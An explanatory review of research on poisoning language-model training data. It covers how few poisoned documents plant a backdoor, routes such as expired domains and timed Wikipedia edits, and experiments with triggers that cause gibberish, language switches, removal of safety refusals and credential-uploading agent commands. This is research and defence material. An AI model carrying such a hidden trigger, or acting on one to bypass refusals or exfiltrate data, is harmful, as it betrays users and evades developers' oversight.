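# Data poisoning with a near-constant number of samples, and why statistical dataset checks miss it

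## How data poisoning works and how its size is counted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker slips examples into the data, a developer unknowingly trains on them, and the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as a poisoning attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The attacker needs no access to the training code or the finished model. For years researchers measured the poisoned part as a percentage of the training data, but experiments since 2025 have cast doubt on this practice.

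### The stages of training

Language models learn from text that software has split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Developers measure the size of a training set by counting its tokens. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, using billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. This teaches it grammar, facts and many skills, but it only continues text and doesn't yet reliably answer questions.

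Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand requests with good replies. Post-training covers all the stages after pretraining that turn the model into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through software tools). Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on sample conversations, then train it toward the replies that people prefer.

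People check post-training data much more closely than pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that developers often check post-training data by hand, while pretraining datasets are too large to verify fully. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need more than 1,600 years to read 260 billion tokens, and many current models train on far more.

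### A backdoor, and how researchers measure one

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmless backdoor in some of its experiments, where the model switches from English to German when the trigger appears. Given the opening of an English article about bridges, this model continues in English unless the trigger has been added, in which case it continues in German.

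During training, the model saw some texts in which the language changed after the trigger, and a great many ordinary texts in which it didn't change. The model can learn both patterns because the trigger rarely appears in ordinary text. For the same reason, a tester who doesn't know the trigger can run the usual evaluations and find nothing wrong.

The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. If 285 of 300 triggered prompts produce German answers, the rate is 95%. A model that answered everything in German would score 100%, so researchers also measure accuracy on clean inputs, meaning those without the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021), a review of work on image and video classifiers, requires a backdoored model to do about as well on an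 ordinary test set as a model trained without poison. It also excludes from the success rate any test image that already belongs to the attacker's target class, because that image would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect.

For the language example, Souly and colleagues narrow clean accuracy to the fraction of trigger-free prompts on which the model does not switch languages. They also measure how the model responds to prompts containing a phrase that resembles the trigger. If it switches languages on those too, it has learned the trigger only loosely, and someone could activate the backdoor by accident.

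Poisoning doesn't have to involve a trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to favour one product over a rival in any conversation that compared the two. But most of the evidence on how many poisoned examples an attack needs comes from studies of backdoors.

### Who can add data

Almost anyone can try to poison pretraining data by editing a Wikipedia article, posting on Reddit or filling a website with text, which a developer's crawler may then pick up. This doesn't guarantee that a particular page will end up in a particular dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for ways an attacker could be sure that it would.

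Carlini and colleagues found two ways to poison web-scale datasets. The first exploits large image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, from which users download the images themselves. When a domain on the list expires, anyone who buys it can change what later users download. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of roughly 400 million captioned images. The second exploits Wikipedia, which copies its articles in a predictable order. An attacker who knows the timetable can edit an article minutes before it is copied, and the edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer later reverts it on the site. Both attacks work even when the dataset's publisher is honest. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

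Fine-tuning data comes from fewer people. Developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this has been studied less. Post-training stages that rely on human feedback may deliberately draw on many participants, which Vassilev and colleagues list as another opportunity for attackers.

### Count and share

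The poison count, *k*, is the number of poisoned examples in a training set of *n* examples in total. The poison share is *k*/*n*, which papers often call the poisoning rate or poisoning ratio. A hundred poisoned examples make a share of 1% in a set of 10,000 and 0.01% in a set of a million, though the attacker has done the same work both times. To keep the share at 1% in the larger set, the attacker would have to write 10,000 examples.

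In pretraining, researchers tend to count poison in documents but report its share in tokens, so long poisoned documents add more to that share than short ones. A count of documents therefore does not limit the amount of poisoned text. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the work by Souly and colleagues, notes in its own summary that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page bigger. In the company's view, the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting access to data that will end up in training, more than the exact number of examples.

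Until recently, most studies reported the share of training data that was poisoned. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, call the percentage of training data that an attacker can modify "the standard budget measure in the poisoning literature". This measure suits a common assumption about the attacker. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies mostly kept to shares of 5% or lower because they assumed an outsider who can influence only a small fraction of the data and must avoid alerting the people building the model. A malicious model builder could poison the entire set. Using the share also reflects the intuition that if clean examples pull the model one way and poisoned ones another, more clean data should weaken the poison.

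Sometimes an attacker's access is naturally measured as a share of the data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the whole. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much data an attacker can reach, but it doesn't show how much an attacker needs.

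In 2020, Schwarzschild and colleagues had already objected to measuring poisoning as a percentage. They kept the poisoned share of the training set at 1% while varying the set's size. Success rates still changed, with no consistent trend across attacks, so the share alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. The test couldn't show what does, because the numbers of poisoned and clean images changed together. The models were small image classifiers, which are very different from language models.

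The same difficulty affects the main pretraining study from before 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a budget of 0.1% of the dataset and trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% meant 100 million poisoned tokens in every run. When the researchers lowered the share for one attack, the count fell by the same factor. This design can't show whether the attack depended on the share or the count. Testing that requires runs in which the amount of clean data changes while the poison count stays fixed.

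### What a fixed share demands as datasets grow

In practice, developers train different models on different amounts of data. With a given computing budget, they can build a larger model or train a smaller one on more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best balance, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a model with twice the parameters gets twice the tokens. They estimated that a model with one billion parameters needs 20.2 billion tokens and one with ten billion needs 205.1 billion, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a training set of this size "Chinchilla-optimal", after the model the team used to test the rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the fit with three ways of counting parameters,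 and the ratio stayed around 20 each time.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues made averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the attacker has to get about 155,000 documents of that length into the training set. For a model with 600 million parameters, 0.1% is only about 7,100 documents.

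The table extends the sum to other sizes. The last column turns the question round and gives the share that a fixed count of 1,000 such documents would make up. (The figure of 1,000 is only for illustration.)

| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.014% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0042% |
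| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0012% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00065% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 833,000 | 0.00012% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 9 million | 0.00001% |

The model in the last row exceeds the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, as many real models do. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users will often keep training it well past the optimal point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's smallest Llama 3 model was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. An attacker who needed to supply a thousandth of that training set would have to place about nine million documents.

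If attackers must poison a fixed share of the training data, larger training sets protect the developer, because the number of poisoned documents required grows with the dataset and eventually becomes impractical. Souly and colleagues describe this as the implication of the older work, and they give a reason to doubt it. Larger models see more clean data, but they also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. If attackers need only a fixed number of documents, they need no more for a larger training set, and they have more web pages and other sources in which to place them.

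### Two questions

Experiments so far don't all agree on whether attackers need to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of samples. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in agents, also found that the number of poisoned samples determined whether the attack succeeded. But in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which tested a different kind of attack, success depended on the share. The answer may well depend on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

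A developer who inspects a random sample of the data is unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents. Suppose the set of 260 billion tokens contains 1,000 poisoned documents, and the clean documents have the same average length. The set then holds about 155 million documents, of which one in 155,000 is poisoned. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 6% chance of coming across even one. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the documents, the same reviewer would come across ten on average. Software can scan all 155 million, but it must identify the 1,000 poisoned documents without also flagging a far larger number of clean ones.

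## Pretraining experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) kept the number of poisoned samples fixed and varied the amount of clean data used to train models that match images to captions. The first large experiments of this kind on language models came four years later.

### An early test on images and captions

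Carlini and Terzis worked with CLIP, a model that turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls an image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a new image, the software compares its embedding with those of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. The backdoor attack used a small patch on the image as its trigger and aimed to make the model assign any image with the patch to a category the attacker chose.

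Measuring the attack success rate precisely would have meant training far too many models. The researchers instead tested whether pairs of patched images had more similar embeddings than pairs of ordinary images. Two random photos usually have different embeddings, but in a model with a working backdoor, adding the patch to both makes their embeddings similar, whatever else the photos show. Each data point came from eight trained models.

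With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set held 50,000 examples or 3 million, even though the poison share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 examples it held up to a million and then weakened at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suspected a threshold: once the poison has appeared often enough, the dataset can grow without hurting the attack. The runs with 75 examples suggest that clean data does dilute poison when there is only just enough of it. (Training also passed over the dataset 30 times, so the model met each poisoned example 30 times.)

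The same work also tested a simpler attack, which aimed to get one particular image misclassified. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned examples in a dataset of 3 million, but only 20% of the time with 15 in a different dataset of 15 million. Neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the dataset can explain this drop alone, because the second dataset had more of them and the same share. The datasets differed in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it is a reason not to expect a universal law.

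Larger models were also more likely to learn the backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned it, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it in every run. This fits the idea that larger models learn more from each example.

### Four sizes of language model, trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered randomly through the data. In these 12 combinations, larger models also got more data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of model size and amount of data. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, which added 12 combinations. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds to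 see how much the results varied by chance, for a total of 72 models.

The poison taught the models to write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic gives the example of someone putting the trigger on a website to make a model useless whenever it retrieves the page. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it at any point during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning for the task.

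To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which is high when each token in a text was hard to predict from the ones before it. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of *p*ᵢ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because at that point the text had visibly deteriorated. This threshold is a judgement, but few results depended on it. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for all four model sizes by the end of training, while the attack failed at every size with 100.

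The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, nearly 22 times the 0.00016% share for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The training curves give more detail than the final results. The last column of the table is a rough estimate from the curves Anthropic published for the runs with 250 documents.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when perplexity began to rise |
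|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 140–150 |

The last column doesn't climb steeply from top to bottom, as it would if clean data diluted the poison in proportion. The smallest model learned latest, and its perplexity rose by only about 240, against 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the models differed much less. All four began to produce gibberish after 100 to 125 poisoned documents and finished with similar scores. So 250 documents seem to have been more than enough for the larger models but barely enough for the smallest.

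The runs with 500 poisoned documents had twice the poison density of the runs with 250, so after any given number of poisoned documents, their models had trained on half as much clean text. Perplexity in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models still began to climb after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both sets of runs.

The runs with half and double the data separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and each time the gibberish appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents. For the 2-billion-parameter model, trained on 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens, it appeared after roughly 100 to 200. Larger models learn faster, but that can't explain the similar counts within each set of runs, because the model size stayed the same. However, the amount of data varied only by a factor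 of four, much less than in the comparison across model sizes.

### Changing how the poison is spread out

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues used a cheaper method for their other tests. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers also released its training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many stages of training. The researchers could load a partly trained Pythia and continue training it almost exactly as its developers had, but with poisoned data mixed in. They used the backdoor that switches from English to German, which, unlike one that produces gibberish, requires the model to keep writing sensibly.

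In one set of runs, the researchers trained models for 300 steps and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Each step used a batch of 1,024 text samples, so a run at 0.1% included about 300 poisoned samples. A run at 5% reached that number after six steps, when it had used about a fiftieth as much clean text as the full 0.1% run. Attack success rates were similar across runs after the same number of poisoned samples.

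They then varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but with a higher share per batch, the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the same backdoor.

Souly and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, though they leave this hypothesis for others to test. In each gradient step, the model processes a batch of samples, averages the adjustments computed from them and updates its parameters once. At a density of 50%, 512 poisoned samples fit into one batch and produce one step. At 10%, the same samples take five batches and produce five steps, each of which can build on the one before.

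They don't expect such dense batches in a real attack. If someone scattered 250 documents at random over the 143,000 batches of Pythia's full training, there would be about an 80% chance that no two landed in the same batch. The number of documents would then equal the number of poisoned gradient steps, so the experiments from scratch can't show which of the two determines whether the attack works. An attacker could lose some of the benefit of using many documents if they all arrived together, for instance because a developer had sorted the data by source.

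Another experiment tested whether a model that has already trained on a lot of clean text is harder to poison. The researchers trained three checkpoints (saved versions) of Pythia, from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, on batches made up entirely of poison. The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is, normally falls during training, so they held it at the same low value for all three. Each checkpoint had a high attack success rate after four batches. With the original learning rates, the attack needed about the same number of batches, though the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

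Souly and colleagues also searched for an equation that fitted the Pythia results, and the one they chose has no term for the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

β is the amount of poison. The constants make sense if β is the number of fully poisoned batches, which would give 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The researchers warn that slightly different data or a different choice of permitted operations could have produced another equation. The checkpoints cover only a fourfold range of clean data, so the missing clean-data term means only that no trend appeared within that range.

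All of this clean text came before the poison or was mixed in with it. But clean text that came afterwards slowly weakened the backdoor.

### How constant is "near-constant"?

The finished runs from scratch are consistent with some growth in the number of poisoned documents required. For every model size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the threshold lies between the two. It could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest without changing any outcome. The threshold would then have grown about 2.5-fold while the data grew nearly 22-fold, or roughly as the 0.3 power of dataset size.

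If this were true and the trend continued up to 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, an attacker would need about 840 documents, compared with about nine million to poison 0.1% of the training data. The training curves suggest even less growth, or none. So for this backdoor, it hardly matters to an attacker whether the number is exactly constant or rises slowly.

The larger uncertainty is whether the pattern continues that far. The biggest dataset in these experiments had 260 billion tokens, and Llama 3's was nearly 60 times larger. The models from Souly and colleagues also had at most about 40 training tokens per parameter, while the smallest Llama 3 model had around 1,900. If large models resist dilution partly because they learn faster, a fixed number of poisoned documents would be most likely to fail on a small model trained on an enormous amount of text. A fourfold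 change in data is too small to settle whether it would.

The behaviours were also simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers how hidden backdoors might spread through systems of AI agents, accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible. But it points out that the models learned only to write gibberish, not to steal data, and that even the largest was much smaller than leading models. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

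Such behaviours are missing from the pretraining runs for a practical reason. A model fresh from pretraining hasn't yet learned to refuse, so it will often continue a harmful text with more harmful text, with or without the trigger. To test a backdoor that removes refusals, the researchers would have had to complete pretraining and then safety training for every run. They tested that kind of backdoor in fine-tuning instead, where the number of poisoned samples again mattered most.

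"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned documents needed for a given attack stays about the same as the dataset grows. It doesn't mean that 250 documents will plant any backdoor in any model. A harder behaviour could need 100,000 documents and still need about 100,000 in a dataset ten times larger.

### Harder behaviours and later experiments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a much harder behaviour, in which an agent runs a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then trained them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data.

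Most of their runs used a poison share of 0.1%, or about half a million short documents in 100 billion tokens. They also ran a smaller set of tests with fixed numbers of poisoned documents. The table gives results for a trigger that doesn't occur in ordinary text. An attack on a prompt counted as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison share | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
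|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

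With a second trigger, made of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, 250 documents also gave 0% at all three sizes, although the same number had been enough for gibberish.

However, Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents, about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so their 2,500 documents contained only slightly more text than the earlier 250. The attack barely worked even with this similar amount of poisoned text. The agents had also gone through several stages of clean training before the test, so the results can't show whether a model never learned the backdoor or learned it and then lost it.

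The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data determines the attack's success. The middle-sized model was the most vulnerable, but the three models should have given similar results if the number determined success, and the smallest should have been the most vulnerable if the share did. However, each row is a single run, and chance strongly affects the results. When the researchers repeated the attack on the 1.7-billion-parameter model three times, with about ten times as much poison in a larger dataset, the success rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, below the 20.8% in the table.

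Their main runs are more informative about model size because all three models read the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, which kept both the count and the share constant. With the more natural trigger, the average success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. This agrees with what Carlini and Terzis saw in image models and supports the idea that the same poison is more effective on larger models.

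Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models favour one company over its rival without using a trigger. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. At the lowest share, the poison raised the preference for the attacker's company by 3 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11 in the largest. However, the larger models were also trained on more data, so at the same share the largest received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

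Graf and colleagues didn't set out to separate the effect of the poison's count from that of its share of the training data, but some of their runs happened to contain similar amounts of poison and can be roughly compared. The 65-million-parameter model at a share of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In both comparisons the share differed by a factor of ten and the effect was nearly the same, as one would expect if the count mattered most. Another pair fits less well. With 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11. The poison also consisted of 40 short texts repeated many times, which a developer might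 remove as duplicates. Most of the effect faded after fine-tuning, especially in the larger models.

Developers have also put harmless backdoors into models intended for public release. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models in three sizes, contains two triggers that switch the language, so that other researchers can practise finding them. The developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger and showed each sample once. That is about a hundred times the number in the gibberish experiments, but they tried only one number, so it's unclear how few would have been enough.

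Backdoors aren't the only way poison can harm a model, and for general damage the share remains a natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × (poison share)^*a*

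The increase is relative to a matching model trained without poison. If the share of poisoned data falls by a factor of ten, the damage falls by a factor of 10^*a*, where *a* depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than most work on backdoors. They also trained each poisoned model on the same amount of data as its clean counterpart, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data rose together, and it's impossible to tell from these runs alone which one caused the damage.

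There is still good reason to expect the two kinds of harm to behave differently. Corrupted text interferes with predictions that the model also learns from clean text, so more clean text can correct them. Clean text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it gives the model almost no examples of how to respond correctly to the trigger.

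## Fine-tuning experiments that vary clean and poisoned data separately

A fine-tuning run can take less than an hour, so researchers can repeat it with many combinations of clean and poisoned data. *SilentCall* trained one of its smaller agents in about 25 minutes on four graphics processors, and used 161 runs in its main test of how much poison an attack needs. Researchers can keep the model and 50 poisoned examples fixed while raising the clean data from a thousand examples to a hundred thousand, which would be far too expensive in pretraining. They can also test backdoors that remove refusals, which the pretraining runs had to leave out.

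### Earlier experiments

The first studies of poisoned fine-tuning data for language models showed that small numbers of poisoned examples could work, but they didn't vary the clean data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten classification datasets. They added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples, which taught the models to classify any text mentioning a certain name as positive. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, even though the test tasks weren't in its training data. When the poisoned examples had to be correctly labeled, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

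The amount of clean data stayed about the same, so the poison count and the poison share rose together. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make models fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They used 756 poisoned examples each time but spread them over between 2 and 72 of the training tasks. With only two poisoned tasks, the trigger lowered the model's scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a model without poison. Spreading the same number of examples over more tasks made the attack much stronger, so its strength depended on more than the poison count and share.

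Wan and colleagues got mixed results on model size. Larger models learned the attack on classification more easily, but the 11-billion-parameter model resisted the attack on arbitrary tasks better than the smaller ones did. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues studied the effect of size in 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. Larger models generally learned more harmful behaviour from the same data, although the Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend.

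Only one of the three datasets contained a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Larger models seemed to learn this more readily too, but the trend was weak enough that it could have been chance. Because every dataset was the same size, the experiments provide good evidence about the effect of model size but none about whether clean data dilutes poison.

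### A hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues varied the clean data directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The training data contained harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer, an equal number without the trigger and with a refusal, and many harmless instructions. Each run made one pass over the data, and the researchers took the median of five runs for each setting.

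For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. The poisoned models also continued to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger or contained a similar-looking phrase instead. GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. The researchers couldn't determine why it needed more, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how the service trains models.

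The experiments always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, so the larger datasets had more harmless instructions but no more refusals of harmful questions, which are the clean examples most like the poison. A developer who made a real dataset ten times larger would probably add more refusals as well, and these runs can't show whether that would weaken the attack.

A second experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo largely avoids this problem. It used the backdoor that switches from English to German. All the clean examples were English questions with English answers, in the same format as the poison. The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. For all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. If the attack needed 5% of the data at every size, poisoning the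 largest dataset would take 5,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples required could have risen from 50 to 90 as the dataset grew without leaving the reported range, and the researchers ran most settings for the largest dataset only once because of the cost. The clean questions also came from just two collections, so they were less varied than the data a developer would normally use. But even a rise from 50 to 90 is less than a doubling, while a constant share would have required a hundred times as many poisoned examples for a dataset a hundred times larger.

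### How slowly the requirement grows

As they had for Pythia, Souly and colleagues looked for an equation that would describe the Llama results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of basic mathematical operations and looks for simple formulas that fit. It produced:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

Here *n* is the dataset size and *k* is the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the exponent −0.86^*k* equals −1, so the formula gives a success rate of 0.86/*n*, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example moves the exponent 14% closer to zero. As the exponent approaches zero, *n* raised to that power approaches 1, and the success rate levels off at 86%.

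Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples are poisoned. Then 0.86^20 is about 0.049, and 1,000^(−0.049) is about 0.71, so the formula gives a success rate of about 61%. If the dataset grows to 100,000 examples and the attacker still has 20, the rate drops to about 49%. The added clean data dilutes the poison a little, but the attacker can get back to 61% with about 23.4 poisoned examples, or 3.4 more than before, whereas keeping the poisoned share at 2% would take 2,000.

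For the success rate to stay the same, 0.86^*k* multiplied by the logarithm of *n* has to stay the same. Solving for *k* gives:

*k* ≈ 6.6 × ln(ln *n*) + a constant

The formula takes the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows very slowly. Squaring the dataset's size adds only about 4.6 to the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs, so going from 1,000 examples to a million raises that number from 20 to about 25.

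As with the Pythia equation, Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well. For example, if the number of poisoned examples required grew as *n*^0.034, it would also rise from 20 to 23.4. For a dataset of ten million examples, that formula gives about 27 and the double logarithm about 26, so the choice between them hardly matters for a fine-tuning dataset of any realistic size.

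There are other signs that the equation is only a rough summary. It can't give a success rate above 86%, yet one Llama model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests. The researchers also set out to find formulas that included the dataset's size, so the presence of *n* isn't in itself evidence that size matters. Their similar equation for the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*), gives an 80% success rate at about 32 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and 37 in the largest, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. Rounding may explain the gap, because a small change to the 0.9 changes the result a lot.

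### Learning rate and the order of the data

The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate 16-fold for the language-switching backdoor, using datasets of 1,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest rate and 20 at the highest. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

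This fits earlier results from Wan and colleagues. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the success rate of their attack fell from 92.8% to 29.9%. Stopping after two passes over the data instead of ten reduced it to 21.4%. These changes also lowered the model's performance on its ordinary tasks, by 8 and 4.5 percentage points respectively, so a developer who used either one would give up performance without knowing whether the data was poisoned.

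Souly and colleagues also compared Llama runs with the poisoned examples scattered throughout the data, all at the start, or all at the end. Scattering them worked best. Putting them at the start mostly failed, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Putting them at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples but not with 20.

When the poison came at the end of training, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. The researchers suspect that clean fine-tuning makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards, but they say they have no good explanation. The result also conflicts with their pretraining experiments on Pythia, where the amount of earlier clean training had no visible effect. The finding that dataset size barely matters therefore applies mainly to poison mixed randomly through the data, which is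 the more realistic case because an attacker usually can't control the order of training. Poison at the end also became much less effective when the learning rate fell during training.

### A backdoor that needed hundreds of examples

*SilentCall* tested a more complicated behaviour. Its agents carry out software tasks by issuing commands, and the date in their instructions triggers a backdoor that makes them issue an extra command to upload the user's credentials. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent issued the extra command in at least 90% of triggered conversations.

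No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and with a count that large, a smaller share of poison could be enough. Share alone did not determine the outcome, since 22 of the 48 runs with a poison share between 25% and 35% succeeded and the rest failed.

*SilentCall* also groups the runs by poison share and finds no steady trend, but this is weaker evidence. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs with a share below 15% and in 21 of the 24 with a share above 55%. The installation rate dips once between these groups, which could easily be chance. Runs with more poisoned examples also tended to have a higher share, so some relationship between share and installation would appear even if only the count mattered.

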